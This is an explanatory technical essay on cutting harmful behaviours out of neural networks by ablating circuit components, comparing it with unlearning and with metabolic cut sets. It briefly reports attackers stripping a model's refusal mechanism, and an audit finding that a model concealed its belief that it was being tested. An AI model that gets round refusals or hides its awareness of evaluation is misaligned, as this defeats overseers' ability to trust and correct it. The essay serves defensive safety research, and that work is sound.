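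An engineer who wants a cut with low utility loss can run a similar loop that collects routes instead of blocking sets. Suppose that the utility losses in the four-component example are additive, with 9 for $m$, 3 for $p$, 2 for $q$ and 4 for $r$, and that the engineer knows only the route $\{m,p\}$.

1. The cheapest way to hit this route is to remove $p$, at a cost of 3. The behaviour survives.
2. The survivors must therefore contain another route. Further ablations show that it is $\{m,q,r\}$.
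3. The cheapest set that hits both routes is $\{p,q\}$, at a cost of 5. Removing it stops the behaviour.

Every full cut must hit both of these routes, so its cost is at least 5. If $F$ is monotone, the loop can therefore prove that a cut has the minimum cost without listing every route.

### When restoring a component stops the behaviour

Hadad and colleagues use a network of six components and two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to show how monotonicity can fail. Component $v_1$ carries $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ both carry $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and $v_6$ always carries 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

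Component $v_1$ produces this output by itself. Adding $v_2$ makes the output wrong, and adding $v_3$ as well corrects it. The routes are $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that take one component from $\{v_2,v_3\}$ and one from $\{v_4,v_5\}$. Removing at least one component from each of the five routes requires removing at least three components, such as $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Yet removing $v_1$ alone from the full network stops the behaviour by making the output a constant 0. If the engineer then removes $v_2$ and $v_4$ too, the remaining components output $x_2$ again.

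A set that hits every route is a cut even without monotonicity, because any surviving components that still produced the behaviour would have to contain a route. It also remains a cut whatever the engineer removes later. Monotonicity rules out cuts like $\{v_1\}$, which miss some routes and work only because the remaining signals happen to cancel. These cuts can require removing less, but a later removal can undo them.

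Another example from Hadad and colleagues uses ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For an input $x$ between 0 and 1, three components each output $x$, and the network computes $v_1 - v_2 + v_3 = x$. Removing $v_1$ changes the output to 0, removing $v_2$ changes it to $2x$, and removing both leaves it at $x$. If an engineer stopped a behaviour by ablating $v_1$, also ablating $v_2$ would fully restore it.

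#### A condition that guarantees monotonicity

Hadad and colleagues proved that faithfulness is monotone if the test for it is strict enough. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every input in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ and for every set of replacement values that the removed components could take on inputs in a region $\mathcal{Z}'$. $\mathcal{Z}'$ must contain $\mathcal{Z}$, and the possible activations must be closed under concatenation. This means that if some components can take one set of values on one input, and other components can take another set on a different input, then some input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ produces both sets at once.

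Adding a component to the circuit swaps its replacement value for its true value on the input $z$. Because $z$ belongs to $\mathcal{Z}'$ and all mixtures are possible, the test on the smaller circuit already covered that case, so testing a larger circuit adds no new cases.

Closure is a strong requirement, and the ReLU example violates it. Components $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always equal, so no input gives 0.2 for one and 0.7 for the other. Heads that read the same residual stream are likely to be correlated too. The proof also assumes that each component in the circuit keeps the value it has in the intact model. In a deep network, a circuit component that reads from a replaced one will often compute a different value. Engineers therefore have to check whether monotonicity holds for a language model. They can look for violations by restoring randomly chosen components to an ablated model and seeing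 whether the behaviour ever stops.

#### Components that suppress a behaviour

In the ReLU network, $v_2$ suppresses the output, so removing it makes the output stronger. A language model can similarly contain both harmful abilities and a tendency to refuse. The attackers in *Decoy Direction Optimization* remove this tendency, which makes harmful output more likely.

Road networks have a similar effect, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 50 cars on it. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with its narrow road. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 10 minutes on a narrow road and 25 on a wide one, for a total of 35. Now suppose the city builds an instant link between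 the midpoints of the two routes. A narrow road takes at most 20 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one, so every driver uses both narrow roads and the link. The trip now takes 40 minutes, and closing the link would save everyone 5 minutes.

Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can speed up traffic, requires drivers who each choose the fastest route for themselves. It can't occur in the interdiction problem, where the follower maximises the total flow, because any flow that is possible after a removal was possible before it. Removing a component from a model can have a similar effect and strengthen a behaviour, but this happens because some components contribute negatively to the behaviour, not because anyone chooses a route.

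Suppressors are manageable if every component either always promotes the behaviour or always suppresses it. The engineer leaves the suppressors alone, and $F$ is then monotone in the promoters, so the hitting-set results apply to them. Components that do both are harder to handle. In the XOR network, for example, $v_2$ spoils the output of $v_1$ but produces the right answer together with $v_4$. A head that feeds both a harmful computation and a refusal could be another example. Cutting only its edge to the harmful computation may be better than removing the whole head.

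### Experiments on small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small image models. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), respectively, and the fourth estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the digit model and, in the other three, convolutional filters, each of which detects a local pattern.

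They searched for circuits by removing components one at a time and keeping each removal that left the circuit faithful. In one version, they checked faithfulness on a few sample inputs. In the other, a verification program had to prove that the circuit's output stayed within a tolerance of the full model's for every input in a small neighbourhood of those samples. They joined the circuit and the full model into a single network with a shared input so that the program could bound the difference between the two outputs. They also ran the verifier on the circuits found by the sample-based search.

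| Model | Components | Circuit size, samples | Circuit size, proof | Sample-based circuits that passed verification | Time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The search with proofs needed, on average, at most about three extra components, and all of its circuits passed. More than half of the circuits that looked faithful on the samples failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. These results depend heavily on the choice of neighbourhood. When Hadad and colleagues made it five times as wide for the digit model, none of the sample-based circuits passed, and the proven circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

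They ran a similar comparison for replacement values. Between 38 and 58 percent of the circuits found with zero ablation stayed faithful for all replacement values in the region, as did 33 to 63 percent of those found with mean ablation.

These experiments were about circuits that preserve an output, but sampling has the same weakness for cuts. Certifying a cut would be simpler in one respect, because the verifier would only have to show that the ablated model's harmful score stays low throughout a region, without comparing the model to a second network.

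Hadad and colleagues tested the duality on 50 digit images, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network with 31 neurons has 4,991 such sets. No faithful circuit was smaller than the bound from the hitting sets. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit the same size as the bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

The approach is far from practical for language models. GPT-2 Small has about 260 billion sets of three edges, and the verifier took roughly 20 seconds per neuron tested in the 31-neuron model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification still has major difficulties with transformers.

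### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies larger models and gives no proofs. It uses three kinds of gate to describe how a component's inputs can relate to one another.

| Gate | The component stays active if | To stop it, a cut must remove |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all its inputs survive | any one input |
| OR | at least one input survives | every input |
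| ADDER | the surviving inputs add up to enough | enough inputs to bring the sum below the threshold |

The last row depends on the threshold. If three inputs each contribute 1, the ADDER behaves like an AND gate with a threshold of 3 and like an OR gate with a threshold of 1. A threshold of 2 gives the case where any two of three heads are enough. Chen and colleagues want to remove an ADDER's whole effect, so they count all its inputs as necessary.

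If losses add up, the smallest loss needed to cut a formula made of AND and OR gates can sometimes be computed gate by gate. For an AND gate, it is the smallest of the inputs' losses, because cutting any one input is enough, while for an OR gate it is their sum, because every input must be cut. Take $m \wedge (p \vee (q \wedge r))$ with the earlier losses. Cutting $q \wedge r$ loses 2, and also cutting $p$ brings the loss for the OR gate to 5. The smallest loss for the whole formula is the smaller of 9 and 5, which matches the cut $\{p,q\}$. The rule is exact if each component appears only once in the formula. If one component feeds several gates, removing it once can count towards several cuts, so the rule may overestimate the loss.

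#### Why common search methods miss part of a cut

Most methods for finding circuits start from a normal run and replace signals one by one with signals from an altered prompt, which Chen and colleagues call noising. Noising finds every input of an AND gate, because replacing any one of them changes the gate's output. It can't find all the inputs of an OR gate, because the remaining inputs keep the gate on when one is replaced. Denoising starts from the altered run and restores the original signals one by one. It finds every input of an OR gate, since any one of them is enough to switch the gate on, but it misses inputs of AND gates. Both methods find the inputs of ADDER gates.

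A smallest faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, and a smallest cut needs only one from each AND gate. Noising is therefore suited to finding a route, and denoising to finding a cut. An engineer who deletes a circuit found by noising may leave most of an OR gate's inputs in place.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. In the main task, the model reads that Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it has to predict "Mary". They removed either one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing one edge had about as much effect as removing two for AND gates, little effect for OR gates, and much less effect than removing two for ADDER gates.

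They also compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Deleting circuits found by noising and denoising together damaged performance more than deleting circuits found by noising alone, which is direct evidence that the search method affects the quality of a cut. Noising alone also gave less consistent results from run to run, since it keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate. With the EdgePruning method and 5,000 edges, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by an average of about 510 more edges than circuits found by both did.

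The labels are less reliable than the comparison of removals. They depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of edges, and a mismatch can make ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so we don't yet know what share of a language model's gates are ORs.

### How hard it is to find the smallest cut

A computer can find the minimum full cut in a flow network in polynomial time, but the true-or-false translation loses this advantage. In the group of friends from the hardness proof for interdiction, each person can represent a component and each pair of friends a route. The smallest cut is then the smallest set of people that includes at least one person from every pair. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A small network can implement this example with an AND gate for each pair and one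 OR gate that combines their outputs, as long as the engineer can remove only the components that represent people.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the complexity of circuit discovery in 2025, and Hadad and colleagues cite their work among the results showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable. Adolfi and colleagues also found a weaker version of the problem that is easy to solve. Their method puts the components in some order and uses binary search to find a $k$ such that removing the first $k$ components leaves the circuit faithful but removing the next one as well breaks it. Searching the 11,611 edges of GPT-2 Small this way would take about 14 tests. For an interdictor, the first $k+1$ components form a cut, but that cut could include most of the model.

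A slower search gives a much better cut. The engineer removes every component, then restores them one at a time, undoing any restoration that brings the behaviour back. This takes one test per component, and if $F$ is monotone the result is a minimal cut, meaning every component in it is needed. It may not be the least damaging cut. In the four-component example, restoring in the order $m, p, q, r$ gives the cut $\{p,r\}$, with a total damage of 7. Restoring the components whose loss is most damaging first gives the order $m, r, p, q$ and the cut $\{p,q\}$, with a total damage of 5. That order is a sensible default, but it doesn't always find the least damaging cut.

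Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard in general, though Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often succeed in practice. For a language model, collecting the routes is probably harder, because finding each one takes many ablation experiments.

### How much of a model's graph anyone can know

$F$ depends on a model's components, their connections, and which components can substitute for one another. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about these substitutes.

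In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gives the most optimistic recent account. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neuron responses examined have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it's unknown whether the same methods work on companies' models with undisclosed architectures.

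Even if these figures are right, the labels on two neurons don't show whether they feed an OR gate or an AND gate. Two neurons that both detect the names of chemicals might be substitutes, or a later component might need both. Labels may still help an engineer guess, since Chen and colleagues found that the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different ones.

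Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a proposed cut, a natural alternative is a random set of components whose removal causes the same utility loss.

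Two large laboratories have moved away from trying to map models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Another is a growing need to investigate the causes of misaligned behaviour.

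Some newer tools don't map the graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a description can show that a harmful computation is under way, but it doesn't identify which other components could carry it out if an engineer removed the ones now doing it.

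## The cost of a cut: lost usefulness

Deleting a whole model would stop all of its harmful behaviour, along with everything useful it does. The cost of a removal is therefore its utility loss, which researchers often measure as the rise in the model's prediction loss on ordinary text:

$$c(R) = \mathcal{L}(G-R,\ D_{\text{ord}})-\mathcal{L}(G,\ D_{\text{ord}}).$$

Here $G$ is the intact model, $R$ is the set of components that the engineer removes, and $D_{\text{ord}}$ is a sample of ordinary text. Li and colleagues put this cost and the purpose of the removal into a single objective. In its simplest form, the engineer chooses $R$ to minimise

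$$\mathcal{L}(G-R,\ D_{\text{ord}})\ -\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G-R,\ D_{\text{harm}})\ +\ \lambda\,|R|.$$

The first term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. The second rewards poor performance on harmful text, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much ordinary performance the engineer will give up in exchange. The third penalises the number of removals, which is useful because both samples are limited and each extra removal might damage an ability that the ordinary sample doesn't cover.

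### Components with several jobs

Removing large components makes a model less useful because most of them do more than one job. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each task, the experimenters found the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most, called the task's circuit, and ablated them. They compared the resulting fall in accuracy with the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. If each task had its own components, ablating its own circuit would do far more damage than ablating the others.

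In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. For most tasks, removing a whole circuit at this level would damage unrelated tasks about as badly as the target. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

### Costs that don't add up

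In the earlier worked example, nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ carried 5, 3 and 2 units of traffic into $m$. Removing $a$ cost 2, removing $b$ cost 2, removing $c$ cost 6 and removing $m$ cost 7. The costs were additive, so a budget of 4 was enough to remove both $a$ and $b$.

Now suppose the model can also do a useful task worth 2 as long as it keeps at least one of $a$ and $b$. Removing one still reduces usefulness by 2, but removing both reduces it by 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

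| Budget | Best plan | Flow left | Flow left when costs added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Remove nothing | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to less than 4 | Remove $a$ | 5 | 5 |
| 4 to less than 6 | Remove $a$ | 5 | 2 |
| 6 to less than 7 | Remove $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 |
| 7 or more | Remove $m$ | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 4 now leaves 5 units of flow where it used to leave 2. An engineer who had measured only single removals would still have expected 2.

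Removing two parts together can also lose less usefulness than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose removing $a$ or $b$ alone loses 2, only because the same useful task needs both. Removing $a$ destroys the task, so removing $b$ as well loses nothing more. An OR gate in a useful circuit makes the joint loss larger than the sum, and an AND gate makes it smaller.

This matters for the disjoint-routes floor, which finds the component on each route whose removal loses the least usefulness, then adds up those losses. The floor stays valid when removing components together loses at least as much usefulness as the sum of their separate losses, but it can fail when the joint loss is smaller. If two disjoint harmful routes each contain one of the components in the AND example, the floor is 4 but a full cut loses only 2.

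*Circuit Condensation* gives evidence that removing edges one at a time can mislead in real models. It describes further training that makes a behaviour depend on fewer edges. On the task about Mary and John, cutting every edge in the resulting circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. Yet only 15 percent of the circuit's edges mattered when cut individually. These results are consistent with many edges backing one another up, although the 15 percent might account for the whole loss.

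Non-additive costs also affect the choice between putting a weight on harm and setting a limit on cost. Li and colleagues' objective has no fixed budget and instead trades cost against harm at the rate $\alpha$, which in the example means minimising the cost plus $\alpha$ times the remaining flow. The total is $2+5\alpha$ for removing $a$, $6+2\alpha$ for removing $a$ and $b$, and 7 for removing $m$. Removing $a$ and $b$ beats removing $a$ alone only if $\alpha$ is above 4/3, and it beats removing $m$ only if $\alpha$ is below 1/2, so no value of $\alpha$ makes it the best plan, even though it is the best plan for a budget of 6.

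Some researchers instead limit how much usefulness the model may lose. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which means removing knowledge or a skill from a trained model, usually by training it further. They rejected any run in which the loss on ordinary data rose by more than 0.05. For their experiments on dangerous biology, they allowed a fall of at most one percentage point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, excluding its biology and health questions. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) allows a fall of eight points on MMLU and, within that limit, keeps the version of the model that retains the least of the targeted knowledge. Results from two methods with such different limits are hard to compare.

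### The GPT-2 toxicity experiment

Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment appears to be the first to treat removal as a cut through a circuit. They wanted to stop GPT-2 Small from writing abuse. They used 10,000 samples of web text as ordinary data and, as harmful data, comments from a 4chan board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Trying every set of edges was impossible, so they made the choice gradual. Each edge from a component $A$ to a component $B$ gets a weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1, and $B$ receives

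$$w_e\,v_A+(1-w_e)\,\mu_A,$$

where $v_A$ is the true output of $A$ and $\mu_A$ is the replacement value. A weight of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a weight of 0 ablates it. All the weights start at 1, and gradient descent then adjusts them to improve the objective, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The penalty on ablations grows during training, so the search first finds a set of ablations that works and then trims it. At the end, the experimenters round each weight to 0 or 1. (The penalty printed for this run adds up the weights $w_e$, which would reward ablation. It is probably a slip for $1-w_e$.)

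With zero ablation, the search chose 12 of the 11,611 edges to cut. With mean ablation and a slightly lower $\alpha$, it chose 84. Li and colleagues compared these cuts with three kinds of training. Joint fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters to lower the loss on ordinary text and raise it on toxic text. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on toxic text. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to be more toxic and then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.

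| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity of output, all toxic prompts | Toxicity of output, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 | 4.954 |
| 12 edges ablated | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 | 5.027 |
| 84 edges ablated | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 | 4.895 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 | 5.357 |
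| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 | 11.817 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 | 21.339 |

The 12-edge cut raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.016, and it did better than task arithmetic on both toxicity and ordinary text. The 84-edge cut reduced toxicity further and made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity without raising the ordinary loss. But after reading something toxic, the fine-tuned model became much worse at predicting ordinary text (fifth column), which would be a serious fault in a model that had to summarise or moderate abusive comments. The comparison doesn't show that cutting edges is better than fine-tuning, because the two methods removed very different amounts of toxicity. A fairer test would stop fine-tuning when toxicity reached the level the cut achieved, then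 compare the losses.

The fall from 0.944 to 0.567 on the worst prompts probably overstates the effect of the 12-edge cut. These are the prompts on which the original model's output scored above 0.9. If the model picks its words partly at random, some of those scores were high by chance, and a second run of the unchanged model would also have scored lower. The average over all toxic prompts, which fell by 28 percent, doesn't have this problem.

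Li and colleagues define toxic writing as toxic text that the model predicts well. Both cut models write less abuse, but by this definition their behaviour hardly changed. The 12-edge cut raised the loss on toxic text only from 4.954 to 5.027, and the 84-edge cut lowered it.

The small rise in ordinary loss is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model stayed useful, because losing a rare skill may barely change the average. A rise of 0.016 could come from a tiny rise on every token, or from a rise of 5 on about one token in 300 and no change on the rest.

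A smaller experiment came closer to a full cut. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, then tried to make it unable to recognise a 3, using 30 examples. They merged the digits into five pairs that each shared an output, because otherwise they could simply have removed the edges into the output for "3". Their method ablated 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99 to 97 percent.

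The cut reduced toxicity in GPT-2 but did not eliminate it. Nobody tried to restore the toxic behaviour with further training. A cut that leaves the model's other abilities intact may also leave much of what the model needs to relearn that behaviour.

### From deleting circuits to training them

Later work has mostly used circuits to decide where to train a model. *RESCUE* (2026) looks for circuits that cause a model's mistakes. It first ablates such a circuit and checks whether accuracy rises on questions the model got wrong and holds steady on questions it got right. It then trains only that circuit's parameters on corrected answers. *Forgetting That Sticks* uses 50 examples to rank a model's MLP layers by their contribution to the unwanted knowledge, and restricts unlearning to the top ten.

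The loss of usefulness also varies with the piece of knowledge being removed. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) extracts a circuit for each item to be forgotten, then scores the item by whether its circuit is more like those of easily erased items or those of items that survived unlearning.

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a cut with a protected function. It applies the group's earlier work on AND, OR and ADDER gates to find one circuit for the harmful data and another for a useful task, and writes each as a logical formula. Each unit in the circuits gets a variable, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "change". A solver then looks for values that make the harmful circuit's output 0 and the useful circuit's output 1. If no such values exist, some units are in conflict, because keeping them leaves the harmful circuit working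 and changing them breaks the useful one.

Conflicts were common. When the harmful data concerned cyberattacks and the useful task was judging whether a film review is positive, 4 percent of units could be changed freely and 44 percent were in conflict. When the useful task was working out what pronouns refer to, the shares were 16 and 32 percent. These figures may exaggerate the overlap because Chen and colleagues simplify the logic. They treat each ADDER gate as an OR in the harmful circuit, so all its inputs must be removed, and as an AND in the useful circuit, so all its inputs must be kept. Both choices create conflicts that the real gates might not have.

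They then train the free units on the harmful data alone, and the conflicted units on both kinds of data. With film reviews as the protected task, the model's error rate on cyberattack questions rose from 44.5 to 73.3 percent, close to the 75 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Accuracy on the protected task rose from 73 to 91 percent. But average accuracy fell from 62 to 39 percent on seven other benchmarks, which tested abilities the engineers hadn't listed for protection. The rival methods in the comparison did slightly worse.

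Protecting more tasks preserves more of the model's usefulness but weakens the removal. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of protected tasks from one to ten, general performance improved, but the model also retained more knowledge about cyberattacks.

### Constrained minimal cut sets

Biologists have an exact version of this problem. A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions, and a bioengineer may want to delete reactions so that the cell loses one function but keeps another. *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks* (Klamt, Zanghellini and von Kamp, 2025) reviews two decades of work on this problem.

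The basic model assumes that the cell produces and consumes each internal compound at the same rate. This gives $N r = 0$, where $r$ lists the rates of the reactions and $N$ records how much of each compound every reaction makes or uses. So metabolism obeys a conservation law, unlike signals in a transformer. An elementary mode, which corresponds to a route, is a smallest set of reactions that can run together under this law. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of deletions that disables every unwanted mode.

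A constrained minimal cut set must also spare something. *Designing minimal microbial strains of desired functionality using a genetic algorithm* gives the definition formally. If $\mathbf{T}$ is the set of unwanted modes and $\mathbf{D}$ the set of wanted ones, the deletions $C$ must satisfy

$$C\cap T\neq\emptyset \ \text{ for every } T\in\mathbf{T},\qquad \big|\{D\in\mathbf{D}: C\cap D=\emptyset\}\big|\ \ge\ k.$$

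The first condition says that $C$ hits every unwanted mode, and the second that it leaves at least $k$ wanted modes untouched.

In Klamt and colleagues' example, a small network makes two products, and eight minimal cut sets stop the first. One of them blocks uptake of the raw material, which also stops everything else. Only four of the eight leave the cell able to make the second product.

The same test works on the four-component model from the previous section, whose harmful routes were $\{m,p\}$ and $\{m,q,r\}$ and whose minimal cuts were $\{m\}$, $\{p,q\}$ and $\{p,r\}$. Suppose one useful task has the single route $\{m,r\}$ and another has the single route $\{p,s\}$. Removing $m$ preserves only the second task, removing $p$ and $q$ preserves only the first, and removing $p$ and $r$ preserves neither. Two of the minimal cuts therefore preserve one task each, but no cut preserves both,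 because every cut contains a minimal cut and further removals can't restore a useful route.

Synthetic lethals in metabolism are also an extreme case of non-additive damage. They are sets of genes that a cell can lose one at a time but not all together. Researchers have listed every such set of up to five reactions in a model of *E. coli*'s whole known metabolism. *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis* calls a reaction $k$-essential if it belongs to a minimal cut set of size $k$, so a reaction can be essential in this sense even though deleting it alone does nothing.

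Finding the smallest cut set is NP-hard here too, but solvers can do it in practice. A network of 2,000 reactions has about $2.65\times10^{14}$ sets of five reactions, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take over 8,400 years. Klamt and colleagues describe a method that avoids testing every set by treating the search as an optimisation problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. It lists thousands of the smallest cut sets in networks of that size, and later versions can give each deletion its own weight.

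Some of these cuts have worked in living cells. One group wanted *E. coli* to make itaconic acid, an industrial chemical, so they defined the unwanted function as metabolism that yields too little of it and the protected function as growth. The computation gave 945 cut sets. The group chose one and deleted the genes step by step, and the cells produced 0.77 molecules of itaconic acid per molecule of glucose, a record at the time for an organism that doesn't naturally make it. Another group carried out a plan with 14 simultaneous interventions in a soil bacterium and got about half the theoretical maximum yield of a blue pigment.

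The definition carries over to neural networks because it requires only a set of routes to block and a set to keep. The algorithms are harder to transfer because they depend on linear equations that predict what a cell can do after any deletion. No comparable equations are available for a language model, so an engineer has to run the ablated model to see what it can still do.

### The choice of unit

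Bioengineers also have to decide what to count as a unit in a cut. They can delete genes but not reactions, and one gene may control several reactions. Klamt and colleagues report a study in which only 7 percent of the cut sets computed for reactions could be achieved by deleting genes.

The engineer has more freedom in a neural network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation. The two that most directly affect how much usefulness is lost are how finely to divide the model and whether to ablate nodes or edges. If ablating a head is the same as ablating all its outgoing edges, any cut made of heads can also be made of edges. The cut that loses the least usefulness in the finer graph therefore loses no more than the best cut in the coarser one. It may lose much less, because the engineer can leave in place the edges that only useful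 tasks need.

The experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* support this. Ablating a task's most important neurons hurt that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, whereas the gap for heads and MLP layers was at most 5.4 points. The paper also tested features, which are directions in activation space that a second network has learned to pick out, but only in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons.

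But the finer units varied more from prompt to prompt. The heads and MLP layers that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up 78 to 89 percent of a typical example's circuit, compared with about 4 percent for neurons. Cutting neurons may therefore sacrifice less usefulness partly because it blocks the behaviour on fewer prompts. Blocking it on the rest would mean removing more neurons and losing more usefulness.

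A cut can also target single weights, which are finer units than neurons. In an appendix on methods that failed, Sondej and colleagues compared two ways to remove a small model's ability to write Python. One ablated the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on ordinary text. The other ablated individual weights, ranked by the activation entering the weight times the activation leaving it. They found ablating weights "dramatically better" and concluded that neurons are too coarse. But the two methods also ranked their targets differently, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference. Both methods did worse than unlearning by gradient descent.

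Gradients can estimate how changing each weight would affect usefulness. Sondej and colleagues' main method changes a weight only if the step that worsens the unwanted skill would also improve performance on ordinary data, which is true of about half the weights at any time. If the step is small enough, such a change does not reduce performance on that data. They also found that changing the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, or the second matrix of an MLP layer, damaged general performance so much that they left both alone. They got the best results by changing the first matrix of an MLP layer, which controls whether its neurons switch on.

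Removing a direction takes one kind of information out of the stream but leaves every component in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that its findings about whole components apply less directly to such interventions.

### Damage to related concepts

A single utility score doesn't show which abilities paid for a removal. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, measured this in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They use "interference" for the damage that forgetting one concept does to another. If $q(e,M)$ is the quality of the images that model $M$ makes of concept $e$, and $M_{-e_1}$ is the model after it has forgotten $e_1$, the interference with $e_2$ is

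$$q(e_2, M)-q(e_2, M_{-e_1}).$$

Researchers chose 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene as concepts for an image model to forget. They made the model forget each concept separately with each of three unlearning methods, which gave 900 altered models. Each altered model then drew all 100 concepts in the same group as the one it was made to forget.

Concepts similar to the forgotten one were damaged more, but no measure of similarity predicted the damage well across all the groups and methods. With one method, the scene most similar to the forgotten one was among the five most damaged in 56 cases out of 100, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The link was weaker for dog breeds and people.

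In a small test by Benitez Pereira and colleagues, as in *CLUE*, the damage was mainly to what the engineers had left out of the data used to protect the model. They made the model forget football fields while training it to retain either other sports scenes or only scenes unrelated to sport, then scored each image by how well it matched its description. The score for indoor basketball courts fell by 0.1 points when the protected data included sports scenes and by 15.5 when it didn't, which was slightly more than the drop for football fields.

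*I-CARE* also applies minimum cuts, but to a graph whose nodes are concepts rather than to the model's own graph. The capacity of an edge from $e_1$ to $e_2$ is the measured interference. A minimum cut here is meant to protect a useful concept from the side effects of a removal, whereas the cuts in earlier sections stop a harmful behaviour.

In one example, the paths run from Kim Clijsters, a Belgian tennis player, to John Ashcroft, an American politician. Among the strongest 10 percent of edges, none joins the two directly, and the minimum cut consists of three edges, from Clijsters to another tennis player, a racing driver and a singer. Benitez Pereira and colleagues conjecture that preserving such intermediate concepts more strongly would protect the concept at the end of the path.

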